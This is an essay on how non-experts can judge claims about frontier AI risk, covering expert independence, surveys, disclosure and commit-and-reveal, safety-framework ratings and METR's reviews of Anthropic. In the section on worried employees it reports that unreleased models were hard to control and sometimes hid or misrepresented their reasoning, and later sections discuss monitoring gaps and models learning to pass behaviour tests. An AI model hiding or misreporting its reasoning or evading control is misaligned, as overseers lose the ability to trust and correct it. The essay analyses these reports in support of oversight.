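Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the greater number of experts. He objects that followers may be good judges of whom to follow, a point that *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, by Alves and Posselt, explains at length. If sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record all trust her, that is a reason to trust her too, even if none of them could forecast the weather themselves.

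Coady has a point, and an example with invented numbers shows how much a follower's agreement can add. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or useless (right half the time), and that it rains on half of all days. When she predicts rain, a stranger should put the chance of rain at 70 percent. The stranger then learns that a sensible neighbour follows her, and that this neighbour follows 80 percent of good forecasters but only 20 percent of useless ones. The chance that she is good rises to 80 percent, and the chance of rain to 82 percent. If more neighbours followed her after judging her separately, the chance of rain would rise further, but never above 90 percent, because even a good forecaster is wrong one time in ten.

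The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raises a similar objection. Barnett illustrates it with a logic exam in which Anna gives one answer and Beth and Chad give another, but Chad has copied from Beth. Lackey thinks Chad's agreement counts for something if he looked for mistakes in Beth's work, or at least considered whether she was good at logic. If he copied blindly, she would ignore his agreement because he was being irrational, and she wouldn't need a special rule about dependent opinions to do so.

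Barnett replies by asking whether someone who knew Beth's answer could have predicted Chad's. If Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes and never changes her correct answers, nobody could be sure that he would agree with her, and his agreement doubles the odds that she is right. If everyone already knows that Chad trusts Beth, that trust is a reason to believe her, but his copying her answer adds no further evidence, because they would have the same reason to believe her if he had missed the exam.

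When someone carefully decides to trust an expert, that decision is evidence that the expert is reliable, but it counts only once. A security researcher who has checked a lab's past reports and found them accurate gives readers a reason to believe the lab's next report. If she then reposts five more reports without checking them, her reposts add no further evidence.

### Why voices on AI are less independent than they look

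People can be dependent in this sense even if they have never met. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, while one woman uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say that a chicken is male and the woman says it is female, an onlooker should consider it equally likely to be either. *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson, 2021) likewise argues that what to believe when two trusted experts disagree depends on how their evidence is related.

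AI evaluators often use the same tests. If three groups run the same set of hacking problems and the answers have leaked into the model's training data, all three will overestimate the model's hacking ability. Outside evaluators may also depend on the same access, because the company decides which version of an unreleased model they see and how long they have it. If that version is weaker than the final one, they will all underestimate the final model.

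Shared funding and personal ties can also lead experts to agree. Researchers who rely on the same donor have the same reason to avoid conclusions it would dislike, whether it is a charity worried about AI or a company that sells it. Several of the people behind OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 later moved to Anthropic, so when the two companies describe a danger in similar terms, some of the agreement may date from when these people worked together.

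Experts may also agree because they share an outlook, which is harder to notice. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their opinions fell into two groups. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The others expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own and took catastrophe more seriously. Two experts from the same group who agree on all these points may share one basic assumption rather than having reached each conclusion separately.

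Agreement among sceptics can add as little evidence as agreement among people who are alarmed. LeCun dismissed Mythos Preview in response to a post by Aisle, but there is no sign that he had tested anything himself, so his dismissal adds little to Aisle's evidence against Anthropic. His general view also made his reaction easy to predict. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and LeCun's is zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about the danger for decades, puts it near 100 percent. A novice would learn little if LeCun dismissed a new model or Yudkowsky was alarmed by it, and far more if either reacted the opposite way.

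It was more surprising when Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.2 and biology, because he often criticizes the company. His agreement is therefore stronger evidence than an admirer's would be. But he was commenting on Anthropic's own system card, so he could catch errors in its reasoning more easily than errors in its measurements.

### What worried employees add

Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees fear that their companies' strongest models can't be released safely. Some of them work with the unreleased models, an advantage that almost no outside expert has. In Goldman's comparison with a trial, they are like witnesses who were at the scene.

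In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that, according to sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it. Some employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. In their quoted replies, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't dispute that their staff were worried.

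Axios' two dozen sources should count as fewer than two dozen independent witnesses. Colleagues read the same internal reports and hear about the same alarming incidents, and a lot of them joined because they already took the danger seriously. The companies together employ thousands of people, and the frightened ones have more reason to talk to a reporter. Axios doesn't say what share of the staff it means by "many."

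Public statements from people at the same company can overlap even more. Mills quotes Anthropic's head of alignment, who wrote in September that development was becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". That post quoted an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The head of alignment is well placed to know whether Amodei is right, but a novice who has read the essay shouldn't count the post as a separate discovery.

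Still, the employees' testimony is stronger evidence than one person's word. They work for two competing companies, and they don't seem to be repeating an agreed message, because some think the control problem is fixable while others want the companies to stop training new models. Many also own shares or options that would probably lose value if the best models could never be sold, so their doubts about control go somewhat against their financial interest. But investors may like their claim that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones, so that claim doesn't go against their interest.

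It seems fair to treat the sources as two or three independent opinions. They are good evidence that people with access to these models are worried and that controlling the models has been hard, but weaker evidence that the problem has no solution, since even the insiders disagree about that.

### Who counts as an expert

Counting experts also requires deciding who is one. Anderson ranks people who speak about a scientific field from lowest to highest:

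1. Laypeople.
2. People with a science degree, or a professional degree in a distant applied science.
3. Scientists with doctorates in other fields.
4. Scientists from other fields who have a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging how a study used statistics.
5. Scientists with a doctorate in the field.
6. Scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in it.
7. Scientists whose findings other experts recognize and build on.
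8. Leaders of the field, such as members of national academies and winners of major prizes.

She advises giving more weight to people higher up the scale, especially those at the top three levels. A layperson can usually find someone's level with a web search.

Anderson's scale works best when experts publish what they know, but AI companies keep much of the relevant knowledge to themselves, including how their newest models behave and which attempts to misuse them succeeded. An engineer who has spent a year trying to make those models hack into networks may have no doctorate or publications. The scale would put this engineer near the bottom, well below a professor who has never used the models.

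It is also unclear which field to rank people in. LeCun and Hinton are both at the top in machine learning, yet LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe at zero and Hinton puts it at about 50 percent. Neither man won his prizes for work on computer security or virology, the fields that matter when a company says its model can break into a bank or help someone grow a virus.

Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement. A university awards a doctorate when established experts judge that the student has mastered the methods and basic facts they accept. If those experts share a blind spot, their students may well have it too. A degree also certifies what its holder knew at the time, so a doctorate from 2019 is weak evidence that its holder has kept up with the models of 2026.

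Credentials are still useful for ruling out people who know nothing about a subject. Anderson's fourth level, scientists from outside the field who have relevant skills, may be the most underrated for AI. For example, a statistician who knows no virology can see why the laboratory trial with 153 novices was so inconclusive.

### What surveys of AI experts can tell a novice

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About one in ten replied. Of those, 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Quoting either figure alone could mislead readers about what the experts think.

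The survey's best-known finding is about familiarity with ideas from AI safety research. One is instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent of respondents said they knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Similarly, only 15 percent of those familiar with scalable oversight, which concerns supervising systems more capable than people, thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

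Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, which may be true, but the evidence is thin. People who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the view that risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The cause may also run the other way, since people who are worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field also gave respondents short articles to read, which barely changed their opinions, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

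The sample has other problems. It included no more than ten safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. People already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could accuse them of ignorance too.

Field cites a much larger survey, which the research group AI Impacts sent to thousands of NeurIPS authors. Roughly 40 percent of those who replied put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI above 10 percent, which is good evidence that the worry isn't confined to a small group. But neither survey helps much with a claim about what one model can do, because the respondents gave opinions about AI in general, and most would have had no access to an unreleased model.

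### Whether to wait for a consensus

Anderson tells laypeople to look for a consensus in reviews of the published literature, surveys of experts, and joint reports by leaders of the field. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing AI has to such a joint report. More than 100 experts with a range of views contributed to it. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the writers had full control over the report's content.

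The contributors worked on one text and drew largely on the same published research, so their views aren't 100 independent judgments. Their agreement is still valuable because people with different outlooks had a chance to object, and a statement they all accepted is probably well supported. A claim's absence from the report is only weak evidence against it, because a large committee tends to drop whatever its members can't agree on. The report also came out in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

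Governments can't always wait for perfect evidence about AI, but acting on too little evidence has its own risks. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, and One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains it.

Anderson's advice to suspend judgment until there is a consensus works well for some questions, such as the chance of catastrophe. When prizewinning experts' estimates range from zero to 50 percent, a novice has no good reason to adopt either figure, and averaging them would give a false impression of precision. The advice works badly for a claim about a particular new model, because the company may have replaced the model by the time researchers have studied it, published their findings and argued about them.

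Whether to wait for more confirmation also depends on what the reader would do with it. Suppose a hospital hears the lab's claim about breaking into networks. If the claim is true, the hospital faces a 10 percent chance of an attack that would cost it $2 million, an expected loss of $200,000. If the claim is false, it faces no such attack. A weekend of urgent software updates would prevent the attack and cost $20,000, so the updates are worth doing if the claim has more than a 10 percent chance of being true. The hospital's initial estimate is 20 percent, so it should install them without waiting for confirmation. Suppose instead that the only effective protection is to replace its old machines early, at a cost of $150,000. That is worthwhile only if the claim has more than a 75 percent chance of being true. The lab's word would raise the hospital's estimate to 43 percent, and confirmation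 from an evaluator who had read the lab's records would raise it to 60. Both are below 75, so the hospital should wait until somebody has tested the model independently.

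## Arguments and evidence open to outside checking

A hospital that waits for an independent test may never get one, because the company can refuse to allow it. What a company lets others examine is therefore itself a cue to how credible its claims are.

A speaker's case is argumentatively transparent to the extent that the speaker explains how the evidence leads to the conclusion, other people can test the evidence, and the speaker answers objections.

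A long document can fail all three. A system card may describe dozens of tests without explaining how the results led to its conclusion. Mowshowitz made this complaint about Mythos 5.2 because Anthropic never said what result would have put the model over its higher biology threshold.

Technical language is no better a guide to whether a claim is true. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, wrote that the model's attack on a web browser used "a complex JIT heap spray that escaped both renderer and OS sandboxes". A security engineer can interpret that description, but a novice who finds it convincing is only responding to the vocabulary.

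### Judging an argument you can't follow

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can give a novice a reason to believe its conclusion. In one, direct argumentative justification, the listener has good reason to accept the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris calls this a non-starter for laypeople, who need experts because they can't assess the arguments this way themselves. That seems slightly too strong, since few arguments are entirely technical. A reader who knows no biology can still see that a trial with four successes in one group and five in the other doesn't prove much. But a reader who finds no mistakes in the parts they can follow learns little about the rest.

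Indirect argumentative justification comes from watching how experts argue. Suppose that whenever one expert offers evidence, her opponent has a rebuttal, but she never rebuts his evidence. The novice can't tell whether his rebuttals are any good. Goldman calls the opponent's advantage dialectical superiority, and thinks it is some evidence that he knows more about the subject, because that would explain why he always has an answer. The novice must then infer that he is probably right because he knows more. Either inference can be wrong. Goldman warns that coaching can also produce quick, smooth answers, and calls using this kind of evidence "a very delicate matter".

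The signs of evaded accountability that Anderson lists also show in how a speaker behaves. They include withholding data without good reason, concealing methods needed to repeat the work, going to the press before one's peers, and repeating refuted claims. In her example of a refuted claim, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who has never heard of these animals can see that the denier hasn't answered the paleontologist.

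Frontier labs routinely go to the press first, so readers learn more by asking how long specialists had to wait for something to examine. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, published their technical account on the day the company announced Mythos Preview. Anderson's test, which checks whether criticisms have gone unanswered, works better. A reader who knows no biology can check whether Anthropic answers Mowshowitz with a number in its next system card.

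### What a coached speaker can fake

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts "every single time", unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Telling a real rebuttal from one that merely sounds right takes expertise that the novice lacks. Guerrero adds in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that a good coach would train an expert to answer every objection confidently, even when the expert had nothing to say. In Anderson's example, one false reply would have been enough. If the denier had said that two of the whale's supposed ancestors were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but she concedes that nobody could have accused him of ignoring the argument.

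Levy and Guerrero are right that a confident reply is weak evidence, but silence can still be informative. Suppose a speaker who is right answers a serious objection 95 percent of the time, and one who is wrong gives a plausible answer 80 percent of the time. An answer is then only about 1.2 times as likely from the speaker who is right, but silence is four times as likely from the one who is wrong. After silence, a reader who began at 50 percent should put the chance that the speaker is right at 20 percent. This works only if the speaker has seen the objection and it deserves a reply. Anthropic can't answer everybody who posts about it, and Anderson applies her test only where the two sides have engaged with each other.

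A speaker's past conduct is also harder to fake than a good performance. Guerrero would want to know whether an expert has misrepresented opponents, hidden unwelcome results, claimed expertise in other people's fields or sold opinions for money. He thinks such records are valuable but usually hard to find, and that much of what is online comes from experts managing their own image. Frontier labs' records are easier to find than most experts', because critics such as ControlAI keep lists of the labs' inconsistencies.

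The most robust sign is whether outsiders can test the evidence, because coaching can't let them test data they don't have. As Levy could object, novices often can't judge whether a company has a good reason for withholding something, but this is easier to judge when they know exactly what was withheld.

### How much trust each kind of disclosure needs

The table ranks four kinds of disclosure, starting with the one that requires the least trust.

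| What the company publishes | Who can check it | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A result that anyone can verify | Anyone with a computer | The company's account of how it got the result |
| A result that specialists can reproduce | People with the right skills | That some of them have looked, and would say if it were wrong |
| Its methods, but not its data | Specialists, who can judge the design of the test | That the company ran the test as described and reported all the results |
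| A bare statement | Nobody | Everything |

The factors of an RSA challenge number are an example of a result that anyone can verify without trusting the person who found it. Each of these numbers is the product of two large primes, and the security company RSA published them as a public test of how hard it is to recover the primes. Finding the factors of even a small number such as 8,051 takes some work by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. Checking is also easy for numbers with hundreds of digits, because any computer can multiply the two published factors and compare the answer with the challenge number.

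A computer-checked proof is nearly as good. Its author writes out every step in a formal language, and a program that anyone can run checks that each step follows from the rules. The program can't confirm that the theorem in the file is the one described in the press release, so a non-expert still needs a mathematician to read the definitions.

Correct factors also don't show whether a model found them, how much people helped it, or how many times it failed first. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that in November Anthropic released a free tool for proving which model wrote an answer. Such a tool may help show whether a model found the factors, but readers would still have to take the company's word for the number of failed attempts.

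Most non-experts can't check a result that only specialists can reproduce, but they can see whether any specialist has objected. In July 2026, Anthropic publicly described an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message), which it had discovered with Mythos Preview. Suppose a result like this were wrong, and 20 cryptographers each had an independent 10 percent chance of finding the mistake and saying so within a few months. The chance that none of them would is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 percent. If nobody would object to a correct result, then a few months without objections is about 8 times as likely if the result is correct as if it is wrong. But if nobody is able to check a claim, the lack of objections is not evidence for it.

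Anthropic's test of whether a model could replace the company's AI researchers belongs in the third row because Anthropic publishes the scores but not the test problems.

The bottom row includes the warning about encryption that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued on December 5. They said that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and published no methods, so cryptographers have nothing to check.

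### Publishing a fingerprint now and the finding later

A company with a dangerous secret can still do more than ask people to believe it. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke published the string "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed that these were the letters of "ut tensio, sic vis", Latin for "as the extension, so the force", his law of springs. His rivals had learned nothing from the string, but he could now show that he had known the law in 1676.

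Companies can use a method called commit-and-reveal to record a finding now and publish it later. The method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to work out the file from the string, or to make two files with the same string. So a company can write up its finding, publish the string, and keep the file secret. Once the danger has passed, it publishes the file, and anyone can run the calculation to check whether the strings match.

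Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding details made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published 15 fingerprints of documents about flaws and attacks, including attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever was responsible for the software.

A matching fingerprint proves that the company had exactly that file by the time outsiders could see the fingerprint, so the company can't have written it later, perhaps by copying someone else's discovery. It doesn't prove that the file contains anything of value. Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that the files "could be empty". Even after the company releases the file, specialists have to decide whether the flaw is real and serious, and the fingerprint can't show whether a model or a person found the flaw.

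Before the reveal, a fingerprint makes a company's claim more believable mainly because a company with nothing in the file would embarrass itself on a date it had announced. This works only if people will remember to check and the company can't quietly drop the fingerprints that would embarrass it. If it could drop them, it could publish fingerprints of ten contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that came true. A complete public list prevents this, so it matters that, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company never removes a fingerprint from its ledger of software flaws.

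A very short secret needs extra protection. If a file contained only the name of a broken algorithm, anybody could calculate the fingerprints of all the well-known algorithms and see which one matched. Adding a page of random characters to the file solves this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore have published fingerprints of their December findings without giving away which algorithms were weak, but their statement contains none. (A fingerprint would be worth much less if one of the weaknesses were in the hash function itself.)

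### When secrecy is reasonable

Companies often have a good reason to keep evidence secret. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99 percent of the software flaws it had found were still unfixed. Even a hint about such a flaw can help an attacker. Carlini and colleagues report that the model could build a working attack from little more than a known flaw's public reference number and a pointer to the fix, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Describing a flaw can therefore put people at risk even after a fix exists, until they install it.

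In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld even the exact dates of their discoveries. They don't say why, but the dates might help a rival work out which kind of model was capable of them. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for looking for weaknesses, but it also implies that secrecy only delays adversaries, so the value of secrecy depends on how quickly people replace the weak cryptography. The two companies plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027.

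How long secrecy remains justified depends on the danger. A software flaw becomes mostly harmless once people install the fix, so commit-and-reveal suits it well. Weak encryption stays dangerous until nearly everyone has replaced it, and even then an attacker who has stored old messages may be able to read them. Instructions for making a virus may never be safe to publish, because the human body can't be patched like software. A company may therefore be right to withhold biological evidence permanently, so the public can't expect a later reveal to settle whether it told the truth.

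A company can misuse the risk of helping attackers as a reason to withhold information that wouldn't help them, such as the number of failed attempts. Even if it has to keep a working attack secret, it can say how many times it ran the model, how much its staff helped, and what result would have changed its mind. It can demonstrate the model on old flaws that everyone has already repaired. It can also name the outsiders who saw the secret evidence, say whether they were free to disagree in public, and give a date or condition for ending the secrecy. A company that refuses to publish any of this, and gives attackers as its only reason, deserves much less benefit of the doubt than one that withholds only the attack.

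Sometimes a company can prove it has an ability without revealing its method. For example, an outsider could create a new encryption key, keep it secret, and ask the company to recover it. Success would be very strong evidence, but the company would have to reveal which kind of encryption it could break. It would therefore need to demonstrate a finding like the December one privately, to someone the public trusts.

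### Evidence has to exist before anyone can audit it

During 2026, people in the industry increasingly proposed that outsiders should audit AI companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluator METR, argues that this is premature for the risk that people lose control of AI systems. An accountant can audit a company's books because there are rules about what the books must contain, but Cotra points out that AI safety has nothing comparable. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on a test of its behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to pass such tests. She says that companies' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions.

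She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence, and to publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. She expects three benefits:

1. Companies could copy the safety methods that work for their rivals. Competitors find it legally and socially awkward to share details in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish.
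2. Scientists outside the companies could take part in setting standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but stand to gain less than the companies' employees do from moving fast.
3. Other scientists could judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether it investigated properly, and a company can get away with hiring a friendly one.

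The third benefit matters most to novices, who can't interpret the evidence themselves but can learn from public disagreement among people who can. Cotra's proposal would help METR in one way, by creating more work for outside investigators. But it would also make METR's mistakes easier to find, which counts somewhat in her favour.

Cotra admits that transparency will never be complete. Investigators have limited time, and companies redact material to protect their intellectual property. METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Readers also have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying. Cotra says a careful reader of that report can interpret it about as well as she can, which may be true of a machine-learning researcher but is optimistic about anyone else.

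Her argument needs adjusting for biological weapons and hacking, where the most convincing evidence is often the most dangerous to publish, but it applies fully to how companies word their claims. An auditor can't confirm that a risk is "low but not negligible" until someone specifies what numbers count as low.

### How outside raters scored the companies' promises

Vague wording is also common in safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. Most of the raters work for SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

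The raters used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess how a company finds risks, measures them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. They gave these four areas equal weight. On each criterion, a framework scored from 0 percent, if it didn't mention the subject, to 100 percent. Wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial scores for three areas and another for the fourth, then two more checked all the scores for consistency.

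Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, the Emirati company G42 with 24, Meta with 21 and Google DeepMind with 20. The other seven scored between 8 and 18 percent, and the median for all twelve was 18. The raters calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard.

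The frameworks were especially weak on what outsiders need to know to hold a company to its commitments. No company scored 25 percent or more for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Every company scored 10 percent or less on commitments to look for kinds of risk not yet identified.

These scores measure what companies promise, which may differ a lot from what they do. Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could score well for setting a threshold that was far too high. They rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The raters disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason to be wary of G42's third place.

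Rankings also depend heavily on what the raters count. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. It covered a wider range of conduct, including the safety research that companies publish. A non-expert therefore shouldn't read anything into a one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, or conclude that either is twice as safe as a company with half its score.

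The raters' own work is a good example of argumentative transparency. They published 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, and gave quotations from the company's framework and a reason for each score. Someone who knows nothing about AI can look up a quotation, such as Google DeepMind's "may be updated if deemed necessary", and decide whether it commits the company to anything.

Specific promises also let outsiders see when a company breaks one. For example, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, committed in its framework to sharing the results of its evaluations. It then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them.

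## Outside evaluators and the terms on which they work

Anyone can see that a company hasn't published a model card, but the public depends on an outside evaluator with access granted by the company to learn what it knows and hasn't published. In 2026, that evaluator was often METR. Non-experts can't repeat METR's work, but they can read many of the terms it worked under, which METR lists at the top of its reports.

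People usually call a good evaluator "independent", which runs several things together. An evaluator may take no money from a company and still need its permission to see anything. It helps to ask six separate questions:

1. Who pays the evaluator?
2. Who decides what it can see?
3. Who chooses the tests?
4. Who can cut the report or block it?
5. How close are its staff to the company's staff?
6. Does anyone have to act on the result?

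### Payment and permission

The best evidence on the first question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 percent. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers then chose the auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent someone to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working this way were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the change in how auditors were paid.

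METR is in a much better position than the ordinary Gujarat auditors. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its work there in the autumn. It did accept free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so Anthropic can't threaten its survival by withholding a fee.

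An AI company can withhold access from an outside evaluator. Without access, the evaluator knows little more than someone who follows the news closely. An evaluator with extensive access risks losing it by annoying the company. Working with several companies makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models. Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control.

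Companies also have legitimate reasons to limit access, since every outsider with a password gives attackers another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

### What METR concluded, and on what terms

METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim but not with the case for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion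 based on the report alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Three more documents followed in the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their makers' intentions. On November 5, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The terms on which the evaluators worked differed a good deal.

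| Document | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could remove | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Any passage, or the whole review | Risk probably low, but the report is far from enough to rule out misalignment |
| Automated R&D review, November 5 | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Non-public information | Risk low, but the models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |
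| Acceleration assessment, November 5 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Non-public information | Models improving about twice as fast as before |

The October review is the harshest of the three. Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version made them think worse of Anthropic's monitoring than a public reader would.

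METR's reason for agreeing that the risk was low is more useful than the agreement itself. If a model is safe because it is weak, its safety is no reassurance about stronger models. Two weeks later, METR reported that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

### What a veto does to a review

Anthropic could have blocked the October review but removed nothing from it. METR says it made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, and none to its conclusions. The publication of such a critical review is modest evidence that Anthropic doesn't use its veto to suppress unfavorable findings.

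A company's veto over publication hides bad verdicts, but it doesn't weaken the approvals that are published. Suppose an evaluator approves 80 percent of sound risk arguments and 20 percent of unsound ones. An approval is four times as likely for a sound argument as for an unsound one, even if the company would have suppressed a bad verdict. When a bad verdict is suppressed, readers see only silence, which they can't interpret unless they know a review was taking place.

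The problem gets worse if a company can hire several evaluators and publish only a review that approves. With three evaluators like this one, making their mistakes independently, the chance of at least one approval is 99 percent for a sound argument and 49 percent for an unsound one. A sound argument is then only about twice as likely as an unsound one to get an approval, down from four times. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, but a reader can't rule it out from a single favourable review. A company could easily solve the problem by publishing a list of every review it has commissioned.

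### What Anthropic removed in November

For the acceleration assessment, METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and internal measurements from training. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access was better than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

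The best argument for access is a discrepancy that METR found through it. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public sentence was true by that measure, but few readers would have guessed a figure so close to 2, and they couldn't have worked it out from the public report.

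In its review of the same section, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold then in force. A company sets such a threshold to find out before things get dangerous. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, the warning has partly failed, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

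METR could publish its overall conclusions, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in the acceleration assessment. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. Some of these details were hard even to describe without revealing their content. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and says that the table or a note in the text describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

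Under the approach METR published on October 14, it keeps the right to disclose whether a company used its redaction rights, and whether any finding depends heavily on what the company removed. This is very useful to readers, who otherwise couldn't tell a report with unmarked cuts from one with none.

But METR also wrote that the cuts leave readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The headline figure is an example. Using Anthropic's own combined index of many benchmarks, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Most of the team settled on "around twice", though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. They based this partly on evidence that nobody else can see, so someone who wants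 to argue for 1.3 cannot engage with it.

AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That summary leaves out the range and METR's restriction to well-specified tasks, those where someone can state clearly what counts as success. A novice who reads about an evaluation in the news would benefit from reading the evaluator's own summary, which is often only a page long and fairly readable.

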